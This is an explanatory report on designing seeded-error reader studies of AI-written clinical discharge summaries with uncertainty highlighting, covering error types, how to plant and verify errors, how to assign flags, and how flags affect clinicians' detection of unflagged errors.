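# Seeded-error reader studies of AI clinical summaries with uncertainty highlighting

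## AI summaries, uncertainty highlights and the question the studies ask

In a reader study, several clinicians each review a set of cases under controlled conditions. In a seeded-error reader study, researchers first plant mistakes in the texts, so they know where each one is and what it says, and then count how many the readers find. The texts in these studies are clinical summaries written by a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce fluent language. The readers are the clinicians who have to decide whether a summary is fit to use.

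Some software can also mark the passages of a summary that it rates as doubtful. A mark on a wrong sentence may draw the clinician's eye to it, but the marks may also encourage the clinician to skim everything else. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested these effects by giving clinicians summaries with both planted errors and highlights on individual passages. The evidence comes from studies that lack at least one of these features.

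### What the summaries are and who signs them

When a patient leaves hospital, the hospital team sends a discharge summary to whoever looks after the patient next, explaining why the patient came in, what happened, and what should follow. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* describes it as the main means of communication between inpatient and outpatient care. TechTarget reported on a ten-week pilot at Stanford Health Care in which an AI system wrote nightly drafts of the hospital course, the narrative part of the summary. The eleven participating physicians could choose whether to use the drafts.

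A chart summary condenses a patient's older notes for a clinician who needs the history quickly. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a summary tool that ten physicians tried at UC San Diego Health. The physician picks notes from a list inside the electronic record, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, writes a short summary of them.

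A visit note records a single consultation. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial "ambient scribes", products that draft the note from the conversation between clinician and patient. The clinician checks that draft against a conversation they have just heard, while the signer of a discharge summary may have to check it against days of notes that other people wrote.

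The rest of this report uses an invented discharge summary as its example. The summary has 20 sentences and describes a 74-year-old woman with pneumonia who also takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. Two sentences are wrong. Sentence 12 gives her apixaban dose as 2.5 mg twice a day, but the hospital record lists 5 mg. Sentence 18 mentions a cardiology appointment in two weeks that nobody has made.

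In the United States, a clinician has to sign a document like this one. eCFR's *42 CFR 482.24*, the federal rule on hospital records, requires the person responsible for the care to authenticate every entry. In July 2025, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the public insurance program for older Americans, extended their guidance to AI. According to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*, a physician or other practitioner must now sign any record that AI or dictation software has transcribed.

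How closely the signer has to read is less clear. According to CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), an earlier version of the guidance, a handwritten signature signifies "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". Physicians must review and verify a medical student's visit note if they rely on it, but are instructed only to sign a scribe's entry. A chart summary is a reading aid and might never be signed, although Kahl and colleagues hold that the physician is responsible for verifying it and would be liable for acting on wrong information.

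The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician in this arrangement as the final filter, and warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than its reliability warrants. AHRQ links it particularly to time pressure and high workload. Hospitals often bring in AI tools to reduce clinicians' mental load, and clinicians may get that relief partly by reviewing the output less carefully.

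After the signature, few readers go back to the source. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* (Chen, Hribar and colleagues, 2021) used audit logs to see which earlier notes staff opened around 9,775 follow-up visits to an academic eye clinic. Ophthalmologists opened a median of one note per visit, and on average 2.6% of the notes available. In about half of the visits, they opened no note from an earlier eye-clinic visit. The data run from 2015 to 2017, before AI summaries, and an eye clinic sees a narrower range of problems than a general practice. Chen and colleagues do not take the figures as a sign of poor care, since the logs may miss other routes to the same information, such as summary views.

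Time is one likely reason. Kahl and colleagues cite one analysis of 100 million patient encounters, in which clinicians spent more than five minutes reviewing each chart, and another in which notes grew 60% longer over a decade. A summary is meant to spare the reader that work, so a reader who trusts it has little reason to open the original notes.

An error that the signing clinician misses can also spread. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added AI-generated content to hospital records, including tentative diagnoses that the records did not support. LLMs then repeated those diagnoses in later summaries, and standard quality metrics did not detect them. The added content was synthetic and the records predate AI documentation, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in hospitals today.

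### Inaccuracy, hallucination and omission

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had emergency physicians compare LLM summaries of 100 visits with the original notes, and sorted the errors into three types. An inaccuracy is a statement that is untrue or that the source contradicts. A hallucination is information that the source does not contain. If the correct value appears in the source, the error is an inaccuracy rather than a hallucination. An omission is information in the source that the reviewer considers relevant but the summary lacks.

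Kahl and colleagues report a case that fits the first definition. A cardiology note described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as severe, but the chart summary listed it as moderate. They classified the error as hallucination or erroneous information. Under the rule of Williams and colleagues, it is an inaccuracy because the correct word was in the note. Labels vary in this way across the literature, so "hallucination rates" from different studies may not cover the same errors.

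Williams and colleagues give an example of a hallucination in which the summary included follow-up visits to rheumatology and neurology that were not in the original note. In one of their examples of an omission, the summary left out the concern that the patient had overdosed on Tylenol. In the invented example, the apixaban dose is an inaccuracy and the cardiology appointment is a hallucination. If the summary had also left out a penicillin allergy, that would be an omission, but it would not make any of the 20 sentences wrong.

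This is a problem for any tool that works by marking text. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of visit notes that differed by one known error and asked LLM "judges" to score both. Across eight designs, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered text, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where chance would give 50%. The experiment involved no clinicians or highlights, but its results explain why an omission will usually go unflagged. The gap matters because omissions are common. Williams and colleagues found them in 47 of their 100 GPT-4 summaries.

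### What an uncertainty highlight shows

An uncertainty highlight, or flag, is a visible mark on a passage that software rates as likely to be wrong or unsupported by the record. The software scores each word or sentence and flags those whose scores cross a threshold.

Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, describe one way to get such a score for a finished discharge summary. They run the summary through an LLM twice, once together with the hospital record and once without it. At every token (a word or a piece of one) they note the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually stands there. If that probability is p with the record and q without it, then

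log p − log q

is positive when the record makes the word more likely, and zero or negative when the record lends it no support. In the invented summary, a correct "5 mg" should gain from the record and the wrong "2.5 mg" should not. Xiao and colleagues feed this quantity and up to several hundred others into a classifier that has learned from experts' annotations of unsupported facts. The result is a score between 0 and 1 for each token.

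Xiao and colleagues tested the score on 100 LLM-written summaries in which about 2% of tokens were unsupported. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flags that are right, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. A perfect score would reach 1 and a random one about 0.02. Their best results ranged from 0.19 to 0.31, depending on the LLM. This is far better than chance, but at many thresholds most of the flags would still fall on correct text. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct text. The study only compared the flags with expert annotations. It did not plant errors or have clinicians read summaries with the flags shown.

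Software can also flag whole statements. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of LLM summaries of stroke-procedure reports, suggests giving each statement a confidence score and flagging those below a threshold. The invented example works this way, with one score per sentence.

A score based on a model's confidence will miss errors to which the model assigns high confidence. The invented cardiology appointment in sentence 18 may be one such error, because cardiology follow-up is common in the discharge summaries of patients with an irregular heartbeat.

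Flags are also distinct from a doctor's own doubt about a diagnosis. If a record contains the words "possible pulmonary embolism", a summary that repeats them is faithful and needs no flag. A summary that drops "possible" is wrong, yet it reads as more certain than the faithful one. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) reports that when three LLMs summarized or revised clinical documents, they turned roughly two in five of the uncertain statements they kept into definite claims.

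### Counting flags and errors in the example

Suppose the software puts four flags on the 20-sentence summary. One falls on sentence 12, with the wrong dose. The others fall on sentences 4, 9 and 15, which contain a rarely prescribed home medicine, a potassium result and the name of a bacterium, all correct. Sentence 18 gets no flag. Every sentence is now either wrong or correct, and either flagged or unflagged:

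| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 (sentence 12) | 1 (sentence 18) | 2 |
| Correct | 3 (sentences 4, 9, 15) | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Flag recall is the share of errors that are flagged, here 1 of 2, or 50%. Flag precision is the share of flags that mark a real error, here 1 of 4, or 25%.

These flags are informative. A sentence picked at random from the summary has a 10% chance of being wrong, compared with 25% for a flagged sentence and 1 in 16, or about 6%, for an unflagged one. A clinician who checked only the flagged sentences would verify a fifth of the text but could find at most one of the two errors.

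### The two questions

Recall and precision measure how well the software flags errors, but the effect on the patient's record depends on how clinicians use the flags. A study therefore has to determine whether clinicians catch more of the flagged errors than they would without flags, and whether they catch fewer of the unflagged ones.

It is reasonable to expect highlighting both to help clinicians catch errors in flagged sentences and to make them miss errors in unflagged ones. Clinicians have limited attention, and flags can direct it to particular sentences. But if clinicians assume the software has cleared the unflagged sentences, they may read them less carefully than they would in a plain summary, which would be a new form of automation bias. The effect on unflagged text (spillover) could also be positive, if a few flags remind clinicians that the draft is fallible.

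A single overall result can hide a drop in how often clinicians catch one type of error. Suppose that clinicians reading the plain summary catch each of two errors, the wrong dose and the invented appointment, 50% of the time. With flags, they catch the wrong dose 90% of the time and the invented appointment 20% of the time. The average number of errors caught per summary rises from 1.0 to 1.1, but clinicians now miss the invented appointment 80% of the time instead of 50%.

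The balance also shifts with flag recall. If r is flag recall, and if these gains and losses hold for all flagged and unflagged errors, the change in the overall share of errors caught is

0.4r − 0.3(1 − r)

The gain is 5 percentage points at r = 0.5 and zero at r = 3/7, about 43%. Below that, clinicians with flags would miss more errors than clinicians without them.

Ordinary summaries are poorly suited to measuring what share of errors clinicians catch, because researchers need to know every error present, and expert review does not guarantee this. In their work on LLM judges, Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections that other researchers use as reference standards. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript of its consultation. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians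 reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a person or an LLM had written them. The errors they reported can be used to compare the summaries, but the study planted no errors, so it cannot show how many the reviewers missed. The summaries also had no uncertainty flags.

Natural errors may also be too few for a reader study. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reported one hallucination in an audit of 50 emergency department drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, five removed the false statement and the least experienced left it in. This is a direct observation of clinicians checking AI text, but it involves only one error, and the drafts had no flags.

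Planting errors tells researchers where the errors are and gives them enough to study. It also lets them decide which errors get a flag. If the software decided, it might flag mainly the odd-looking mistakes that clinicians would have noticed anyway, and comparing flagged with unflagged errors would then overstate the flags' benefit. To test whether a flag helps clinicians catch an error, researchers can show the wrong apixaban dose with a flag to some clinicians and without one to others. To test whether flags affect how often clinicians catch unflagged errors, they can leave the invented appointment unflagged for everyone and compare clinicians who see flags elsewhere in the summary with clinicians who see none.

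## What makes a planted error a fair test

A planted error is an inaccuracy, a hallucination or an omission that researchers deliberately introduce into a summary. They also keep the correct version. In the invented example, the two versions of sentence 12 differ only in the apixaban dose.

When a clinician signs a summary without correcting the planted error, the researchers count a miss. The count is fair only if the patient's record proves the sentence wrong and the clinician had the means to find that out.

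### Natural errors, faulty records and matters of opinion

An LLM also makes errors that nobody planted. Two of the three ambient scribes that Fox and colleagues audited recorded physical examination findings from telephone consultations, in which nobody could have examined the patient. A clinician who spots such an error during a study deserves credit, but a scoring sheet that lists only planted errors would count that as a false alarm.

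A summary can also be faithful to an incorrect record. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, scripted 20 interpreter mistakes into simulated consultations in Spanish and English. One commercial scribe carried 11 of them into its notes, and another carried 12. In one case the patient's throat itched, the interpreter said it was burning, and both scribes' notes recorded a burning throat. A clinician who spoke only English would have had no reason to question either note.

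It is not always clear whether a writer carried an error over from the source or introduced it. When an interpreter left out a patient's remark about not hearing well, one scribe wrote that there were "no other hearing problems". Rabotin and colleagues attributed the error to the interpreter's omission, but one could equally say that the scribe invented the denial. Reclassifying such cases lowers that scribe's rate of carried-over errors from 55% to 45%. A study of summaries can avoid this problem by planting errors only in the summary and checking that the record is consistent on each point.

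Some supposed errors are differences of clinical opinion. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical experts judge sections of chatbot answers to health questions. When two experts judged the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time about whether it contained an error. Earlier reviewers or an LLM judge had already disagreed about most of these sections, so the figure is probably higher than for ordinary text. Planted errors can also be disputed. For *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, researchers added tentative diagnoses to records, choosing them by billing code. A clinician reviewed 24 of these diagnoses and considered only 14 unsupported.

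### Three ways to obtain errors

**Collecting real errors.** Researchers can take mistakes that an LLM has already made and put them into the study's summaries. In *Mycelium*, a review of test sets for hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) consider natural errors the closest to what happens in deployment but hard to control in number and form. Real errors are often undramatic. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), 42% of the confirmed errors in LLM answers were wrong numeric thresholds, 24% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, and only 10% were fabricated attributions. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), misreading the clinical context was the most common failure, ahead of wrong measurements, confused timing and fabrication. A study that planted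 mostly invented operations would test clinicians on errors they seldom meet.

A collection of real errors contains only those that somebody noticed. When Cecil and Freedman's first reviewers disagreed with the medical experts, the reviewer had nearly always passed a section in which the expert saw an error. A set built from one round of review will therefore over-represent errors that are easy to find. Moving an error to a different patient's summary can also make it look out of place, so it is often simpler to leave the error where the LLM put it and write a corrected copy of that summary.

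Belikova and Rykov also describe a compromise, in which researchers create conditions that make an LLM more likely to fail. For example, they could withhold the medication list and ask for a discharge summary. The model then makes the mistakes itself, but too many of them will be the kind that a missing medication list causes.

Asking clinicians to write the errors gives researchers control over what is wrong and where. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* (Salam, Stüwe and colleagues, 2025), a radiology resident inserted errors into 100 reports, and board-certified radiologists decided by consensus which to keep, leaving 397 errors. Some were transposed letters or words that speech recognition might mishear, which are plausible in a dictated report but less so in text from an LLM. Clinicians tend to write the mistakes they know from their colleagues, so they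 need examples of what LLMs get wrong. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) offers some, based on clinicians' complaints about AI-written visit notes: a normal nerve examination that nobody performed, a dose change that the doctor discussed but that is missing from the plan, and a current illness rewritten as "history of".

Asking an LLM to write the planted errors is fast and can produce many of each type. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method to plant 13 types of error in LLM answers to health questions. Two models first had to agree that an error type suited the answer, since a dosage error, for example, only fits an answer that mentions a drug. Another model then rewrote the answer to include one error of that type. A program compared the two versions to check that the model had declared every change, and an LLM judge checked that the error was present, could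 affect care and read fluently. The pipeline discarded answers that failed twice.

Such checks are necessary because an LLM does not reliably plant the errors researchers request. Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, asked GPT-4 for reports with specified errors, and two radiology readers examined a sample. Both confirmed the intended error in 95% of the reports that were supposed to confuse left and right, but in only 63% of those supposed to contain a false negation. Belikova and Rykov add that synthetic errors may carry traces of how they were made, so finding them does not guarantee finding natural ones.

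A reader study needs dozens of errors rather than thousands, so a mix of methods seems best. Researchers can use real errors as patterns, have an LLM draft variants that fit each patient, and let clinicians choose and edit them.

### How MEDEC built its errors

Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) built MEDEC, the best-documented set of planted errors in clinical text, to test whether LLMs can find and correct mistakes. Each of its 3,848 texts is either correct or contains a single error in the diagnosis, management, treatment, drug therapy or infectious organism.

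Most of the texts (3,360) come from medical exam questions. Annotators with medical backgrounds took the patient story from a multiple-choice question and wrote one of the wrong answers into it, either in the middle or at the end. They wrote the right answer into a matching version.

The other 488 are real notes from three hospital systems at the University of Washington. Four medical students altered 244 of them by replacing a medical term with a similar but wrong one. Software suggested alternatives without access to the note, and the students made the final choice. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, and the student had to write down why it was wrong. A careful reader can therefore find the error without any other document.

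Two doctors then reviewed 569 notes from the test set without seeing the answers. One correctly judged whether a note contained an error in 79.6% of cases, and the other in 71.6%. When they also had to identify the sentence with the error, their scores fell to 65.9% and 66.8%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because about 49% of the notes in the full test set are correct, and a reader who approved every note would score about that on both measures.

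On the hospital notes, the first doctor was right about whether there was an error 76% of the time, but scored 42% when the doctor also had to identify the sentence containing it. In about a third of these notes, the doctor correctly reported an error but did not identify the sentence that the students had altered. Some of the sentences the doctor flagged instead may have been correct, and others may have contained natural errors, which real notes also have.

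A planted error can turn into a matter of opinion, as it did in one exam-based text. A woman has heartburn, fatigue and mild anemia, and in the altered note she completed a test for blood in the stool. According to the answer key, the doctor should have referred her for an endoscopy. One of the two reviewing doctors thought the problem was a missing test for human papillomavirus, and the other found nothing wrong. The disagreement is about what a doctor ought to do, so no patient record could settle it.

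MEDEC tested doctors on notes with planted errors, but the notes were not AI summaries and had no uncertainty flags, and the doctors had no source record to consult. Reviewing a discharge summary is a different task because the clinician mainly has to check whether it matches the record.

### Properties to set and report

The type of error affects how easily readers find it. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), LLM judges distinguished faulty from correct versions more reliably when the fault was a wrong dose, unit or patient identifier than when it was a missing step or misused evidence. No clinicians took part, and the order of difficulty may be different for them. Categories also need to be clear enough for people to apply consistently. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expanded MEDEC's five categories to ten, and reviewers found the wrong label on 7.5%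 of the English test items. About 60% of those mistakes confused "management" with "treatment". For summaries, it is easier to classify each error first as an inaccuracy, a hallucination or an omission relative to the record, and then by whether it concerns a drug, a result, a diagnosis or follow-up.

An error's severity rating depends on the scale. Fox and colleagues collected 44 findings in which scribes had turned a phrase such as "yesterday" into an invented calendar date. A panel rated two of the 44 as important, while 12 were critical under a clinical rubric. Farrow and colleagues used a more concrete test, asking whether the error would change diagnosis or management. Reviewers answered yes in 80.3% of reviews, but two reviewers judging the same pair of answers agreed only 69.2% of the time. Most disagreements involved four types of error, including overconfidence and fabricated evidence,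 while reviewers largely agreed on doses and thresholds. Researchers should therefore name the scale, report how often raters agreed, and avoid comparing severe flagged errors with trivial unflagged ones.

*Plausibility* is how natural the wrong statement looks to someone who has not seen the record. *Position* matters because readers may tire or skim. In a discharge summary, an error's position also tends to depend on its type, because follow-up plans usually come last. If clinicians miss the invented cardiology appointment in sentence 18 more often than the wrong dose in sentence 12, the cause could be the error's content or its position. Researchers can vary the order of sections where the format allows it, or at least spread each type of error over several positions across summaries.

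Finally, a study has to report whether a clinician can find the error from the summary alone or only by opening the record. One entry in the record is enough to expose an inaccuracy, but an invented event has no such entry. *CuraView* (2026), which describes a system for detecting hallucinations in discharge summaries, gives the example of an appendectomy that never took place. The reader has to search the record until convinced that it contains no evidence of the event, and may reasonably stop early. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) points out that other errors can be found only in images or laboratory data. Such errors are unfair if participants receive only the written notes.

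### Four hard cases

The table compares four possible errors on these properties. The third involves another invented patient, whose X-ray report says "possible pneumonia" and whose record never confirms it. In the fourth, the woman on apixaban needs a chest X-ray in six weeks, and the summary does not mention it.

| Planted error | Can the summary alone reveal it? | Where can software mark it? |
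|---|---|---|
| Apixaban 50 mg twice a day | Yes, the dose is ten times too high | On the dose |
| Apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day | Sometimes, depending on other details | On the dose |
| "Possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia" | Only if another sentence conflicts with it | On "pneumonia" |
| Missing chest X-ray in six weeks | Rarely | In the record |

If a planted dose of 50 mg looks odd for the drug, most clinicians who know the drug would question it without checking anything. The error then tests whether they are reading attentively, but shows little about whether they verify the text. Highlighting the dose can add little if nearly everyone notices the error anyway.

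The planted dose, 2.5 mg twice a day, looks normal because many patients take it. For an irregular heartbeat, US prescribing information recommends this dose only for people who meet at least two of three criteria: an age of 80 or more, low body weight and reduced kidney function. The woman in the example is 74, so if the summary also gives a normal kidney result, a pharmacist could work out that the dose is wrong. Other readers would have to open the medication list. Because changing one unrelated sentence can make the error easier or harder to detect, researchers have to check the whole summary and not just the altered words. They also have to make sure the correct dose does not appear elsewhere in it.

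Dropping the word "possible" from a finding leaves a fluent, medically ordinary sentence, and it is a common error. *Possible or Definite?* tested three LLMs on 1,200 clinical documents with 9,184 findings, each paired with the phrase that conveys its level of certainty: absent, probable, possible, undetermined, or mentioned only as something to check. When the models summarized the documents for another clinician, they dropped about half of the findings. They preserved the level of certainty for only 43% to 46% of the findings they kept, and most of the others lost the qualifying phrase altogether. Telling the models to preserve uncertain statements helped, but even the best result kept only 63% at their original level.

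The figures are approximate because pattern-matching software extracted the phrases, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample of them to be correct. About a third of the findings are firm negations such as "no evidence of", so the results do not measure only the loss of words such as "possible". The three models also date from 2025. Even so, the results justify treating lost uncertainty as a separate type of error instead of grouping it with inaccuracies.

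Researchers who plant an error by overstating the certainty of a finding should choose a finding that is still unresolved at discharge. If the X-ray report says "possible pneumonia" on Monday and the doctors confirm the diagnosis on Wednesday, a summary that says "pneumonia" is right. Researchers should also make a large change, from "possible" to definite, because clinicians could reasonably disagree over whether "possible" and "probable" differ enough to matter.

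If a summary leaves out a follow-up, the software has no wrong words to flag, and flagging a neighboring sentence would lead the clinician to doubt something true. The software can still flag "pneumonia" when the summary has only dropped the word "possible" before it.

To catch an omission, the software has to search the record for important facts that are missing from the summary. It can then mark the X-ray instruction in the record, ideally next to the summary on the same screen. Unlike a flag in the summary, this mark also leads the clinician into the record, where they may notice other errors, so a study should test it separately. The study should not count an omission as a failure of flags in the summary.

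Planting an omission also requires a judgement about relevance, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. The instructions for planting errors in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) require that the missing finding would affect diagnosis or care, and that the remaining text still reads naturally. Otherwise, an awkward gap could reveal the error.

### Checks before the study begins

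At least two clinicians who did not write the errors should check each one against the record. If they know which sentences were altered, they may agree that those sentences are wrong without checking carefully, so it is better to mix planted sentences with correct ones and ask which the record supports. Researchers should remove or rewrite any error on which the clinicians disagree. The clinicians can also rate each error's severity and note whether they had to open the record to spot it.

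The versions of a passage with and without the planted error should share the same style. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* used an LLM to rephrase a passage neutrally and then add an unsupported diagnosis to the rephrased passage. Both versions therefore contained LLM wording, so wording could not explain a difference in results. The same method would stop clinicians from recognizing a planted sentence by its tone.

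In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted 127 errors, at most two per report, in reports that experts had verified as error-free. Three readers then independently looked for errors that had not been planted. Salam and colleagues also used three readers. Farrow and colleagues did not verify their original answers, and when they ran an automated fact-checker on some of them, it flagged claims in 55% of the originals. They could not tell how many of these flags were correct.

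Researchers should correct any natural errors they find in the summaries, or list them if they want to keep the text as the LLM wrote it. Even a careful search will miss some, so after the study, someone who does not know which clinicians saw flags should check every unexpected objection against the patient's record. If an objection is confirmed, the clinician caught a natural error, so only the remaining objections count as false alarms.

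In a pilot, a small group of clinicians who will not take part in the main study should review the summaries without flags. If a share p of clinicians find a given error without help, flagging it can raise detection by at most 1 − p, and flags elsewhere can lower detection by at most p. Researchers who want to measure both effects with the same error can therefore use the pilot to exclude errors that everyone or no one finds.

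Researchers who use a pilot to discard planted errors that every reader finds or every reader misses need enough pilot readers to avoid discarding useful errors. If each reader has probability p of finding an error, all n readers will find it with probability pⁿ. An error that 80% of clinicians would find has about a 33% chance of being found by all the readers in a pilot of five, and about a 1% chance in a pilot of 20. An error that only 20% would find has the same chances of being missed by every reader.

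Researchers should re-examine errors that no one found before discarding them. If the record is ambiguous, the error was unfair, but if the record is clear and the error is serious, it may be the kind that reaches patients. Researchers should report how many errors they excluded for each reason, because the detection rate for the remaining errors will not represent all the errors that clinicians face.

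## Choosing which errors are flagged and what to compare

After planting the errors, researchers have to decide which ones to flag and what to compare the flagged summaries with. If they choose badly, a difference that looks like an effect of the flags may come from the errors themselves.

### Running a detector or assigning the flags

One option is to run real software on the summaries and show clinicians whatever it flags. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with LLM-written medical summaries that contained natural errors. An LLM judge rated each sentence five times on how well the source supported it, and the software flagged sentences whose average rating was at or below a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold so that, on average, at most 15% of summaries would contain an unflagged hallucination. The software flagged 88% of the hallucinated sentences that clinicians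 had identified, and 8% to 24% of all summary sentences, depending on the type of document.

If a real detector chooses the flags, clinicians see the flags they would see in practice, including false ones. But a good detector leaves few unflagged errors to study. A detector with 88% recall would miss only about six of 50 planted errors.

Researchers can instead assign the flags themselves, which lets them set recall and precision. Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002) took this approach with breast X-rays in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*. They showed one radiologist 120 images with 95 known abnormalities. The marks covered either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image, and a further condition had no marks.

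*Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* altered three places in LLM-written discharge instructions. It separately varied whether participants saw the accurate or the altered text and whether key passages appeared in bold. The bold type marked important passages rather than doubtful ones, so the experiment did not test uncertainty flags.

Assigned flags can look arbitrary, and clinicians may stop taking them seriously if, for example, a false flag falls on the patient's age. Researchers can avoid this by running a detector first and placing the false flags on correct sentences that the detector rates as doubtful, such as the one that mentions the rarely prescribed medicine in the invented summary. They then only have to decide which planted errors to flag.

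### Why a raw comparison misleads

With a real detector, a raw comparison of flagged with unflagged errors can be misleading, because the detector may flag the errors that are easier to find.

In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003), nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms, first without help and then with printouts on which software had marked suspicious areas. All the mammograms had originally passed as negative, but 31 of the women developed cancer within two years. The software marked 10 of the 11 cancers that were clearly visible in retrospect, but only 5 of the 20 that had left subtle signs. Without the printouts, the radiologists had also found the visible cancers more often than the subtle ones, in 50% of readings compared with 22%.

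Before seeing any marks, the radiologists found the cancer in 113 of 285 readings (40%) of cases where the software had marked it, and in 77 of 304 readings (25%) of cases where the software had missed it. The marks cannot have caused this 15-percentage-point difference.

Detectors also catch some types of target more often than others. In *Mammographic features of breast cancers at single reading*, the software correctly marked all the microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits) but only half of the distortions in breast tissue. A text detector may likewise flag most wrong doses but few invented appointments.

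This bias can be large. Suppose a study has ten easy errors, which clinicians catch 70% of the time, and ten hard ones, which they catch 30% of the time. The detector flags eight of the easy errors and two of the hard ones, and the clinicians ignore the flags. They will still catch 62% of the flagged errors and 38% of the unflagged ones. Comparing the two rates directly would suggest that the flags raised detection by 24 percentage points, when they had no effect.

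The bias may not always favor the flags, because software and people may find different errors hard to catch. LLM judges did little better than chance on omissions, but Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

### Showing the same error in three ways

The remedy is to show each error with a flag, without a flag in a summary that has flags elsewhere, and in a summary with no flags at all. The invented discharge summary has two planted errors, so researchers can make the three versions by moving a single flag:

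| Version | Wrong dose (sentence 12) | Invented appointment (sentence 18) | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flagged | Unflagged | Sentences 4, 9 and 15 |
| B | Unflagged | Flagged | Sentences 4, 9 and 15 |
| C | No flag | No flag | None |

Versions A and B have the same number of flags and the same recall and precision. They differ only in the location of the correct flag, so a clinician has no reason to trust one version's flags more than the other's.

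Researchers divide the clinicians into three groups and give each group a different version of this summary. They rotate the versions for each new patient, so the group that had A now gets B. Over a full set of summaries, every clinician works with all three versions but reads about each patient only once. Every error appears equally often in each version, so how hard an error is to spot no longer favors one version.

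Version C is needed to tell whether flagging the error helps or flagging other text does harm. Suppose clinicians catch the wrong dose 80% of the time in version A and 40% in version B. If they also catch it 40% of the time in version C, the flag on the dose helped and the flags elsewhere did no harm. If they catch it 80% of the time in version C, the flag on the dose did not help, and the flags elsewhere halved detection.

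The same principle makes studies with real detectors useful. Researchers can leave the flags where the software put them and compare each error with the same error in a summary without flags. This shows whether the product helps clinicians with the errors it flags and whether it makes them worse at handling the errors it doesn't flag. To learn how flagging a given type of error affects clinicians' handling of it, researchers have to assign the flags themselves.

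### Spillover and its possible causes

To measure spillover, researchers take the detection rate for an unflagged error in a summary with flags elsewhere and subtract the rate for the same error in a summary without flags. If clinicians catch an unflagged invented appointment 30% of the time when other text is flagged and 50% of the time when nothing is, spillover is −20 percentage points.

Flags may lower detection of unflagged errors by drawing attention away from them. According to *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mark on a mammogram may lead people to search that area first and other areas less. Highlights in text can have a similar effect. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 regular LLM users a tool that highlighted doubtful passages in long answers on general topics. One participant reported not reading the unmarked content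 very carefully, and another said there was "no way" they would verify an unmarked sentence.

Clinicians may also take the absence of a flag as approval. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which presents software for scoring the uncertainty of individual phrases, warns that a user who sees a partly highlighted answer may reasonably infer that the rest "has been checked, which it has not".

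Zhang and colleagues consider the danger greatest when a model confidently repeats the same false claim. Their software learns from how often a model's repeated answers contradict a claim, so a consistent mistake looks certain. When people checked 2,000 phrases from general-knowledge answers, 8.6% of the phrases that the repeated answers mostly supported were wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend that interfaces state that low uncertainty does not guarantee correctness, and avoid visual conventions that imply someone has verified the unflagged text. Researchers running a reader study should therefore report exactly what they told clinicians about unflagged text.

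These two causes should lead to different behavior. A clinician whose attention is elsewhere may never read the sentence about the cardiology appointment, while one who takes the missing flag as approval may read it, wonder about it and still accept it. Patient Care reported a mammography study that fits the second pattern. When the software left a visible lesion unmarked, radiologists were less likely to recommend further evaluation than when they worked without the software. One of the researchers suggested that the radiologists may have deferred to the software's interpretation over their own.

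Flags could also help clinicians detect errors in unflagged text by making them suspicious of the whole draft. One of Mei and colleagues' participants described checking the unmarked parts for problems the tool had missed, but only when not in a hurry. A study that gives clinicians unlimited time may therefore find more of this positive spillover than one with a realistic time limit.

To separate these causes, researchers can include some summaries in which the software appears to have found nothing. Clinicians then know that the software has checked the text, but have no flags to distract them. If they still detect a smaller share of errors than in ordinary summaries without flags, they are probably taking the absence of flags as approval. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) studied a related situation in *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, using mammograms on which the software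 had missed the cancer, including some where it had marked other areas.

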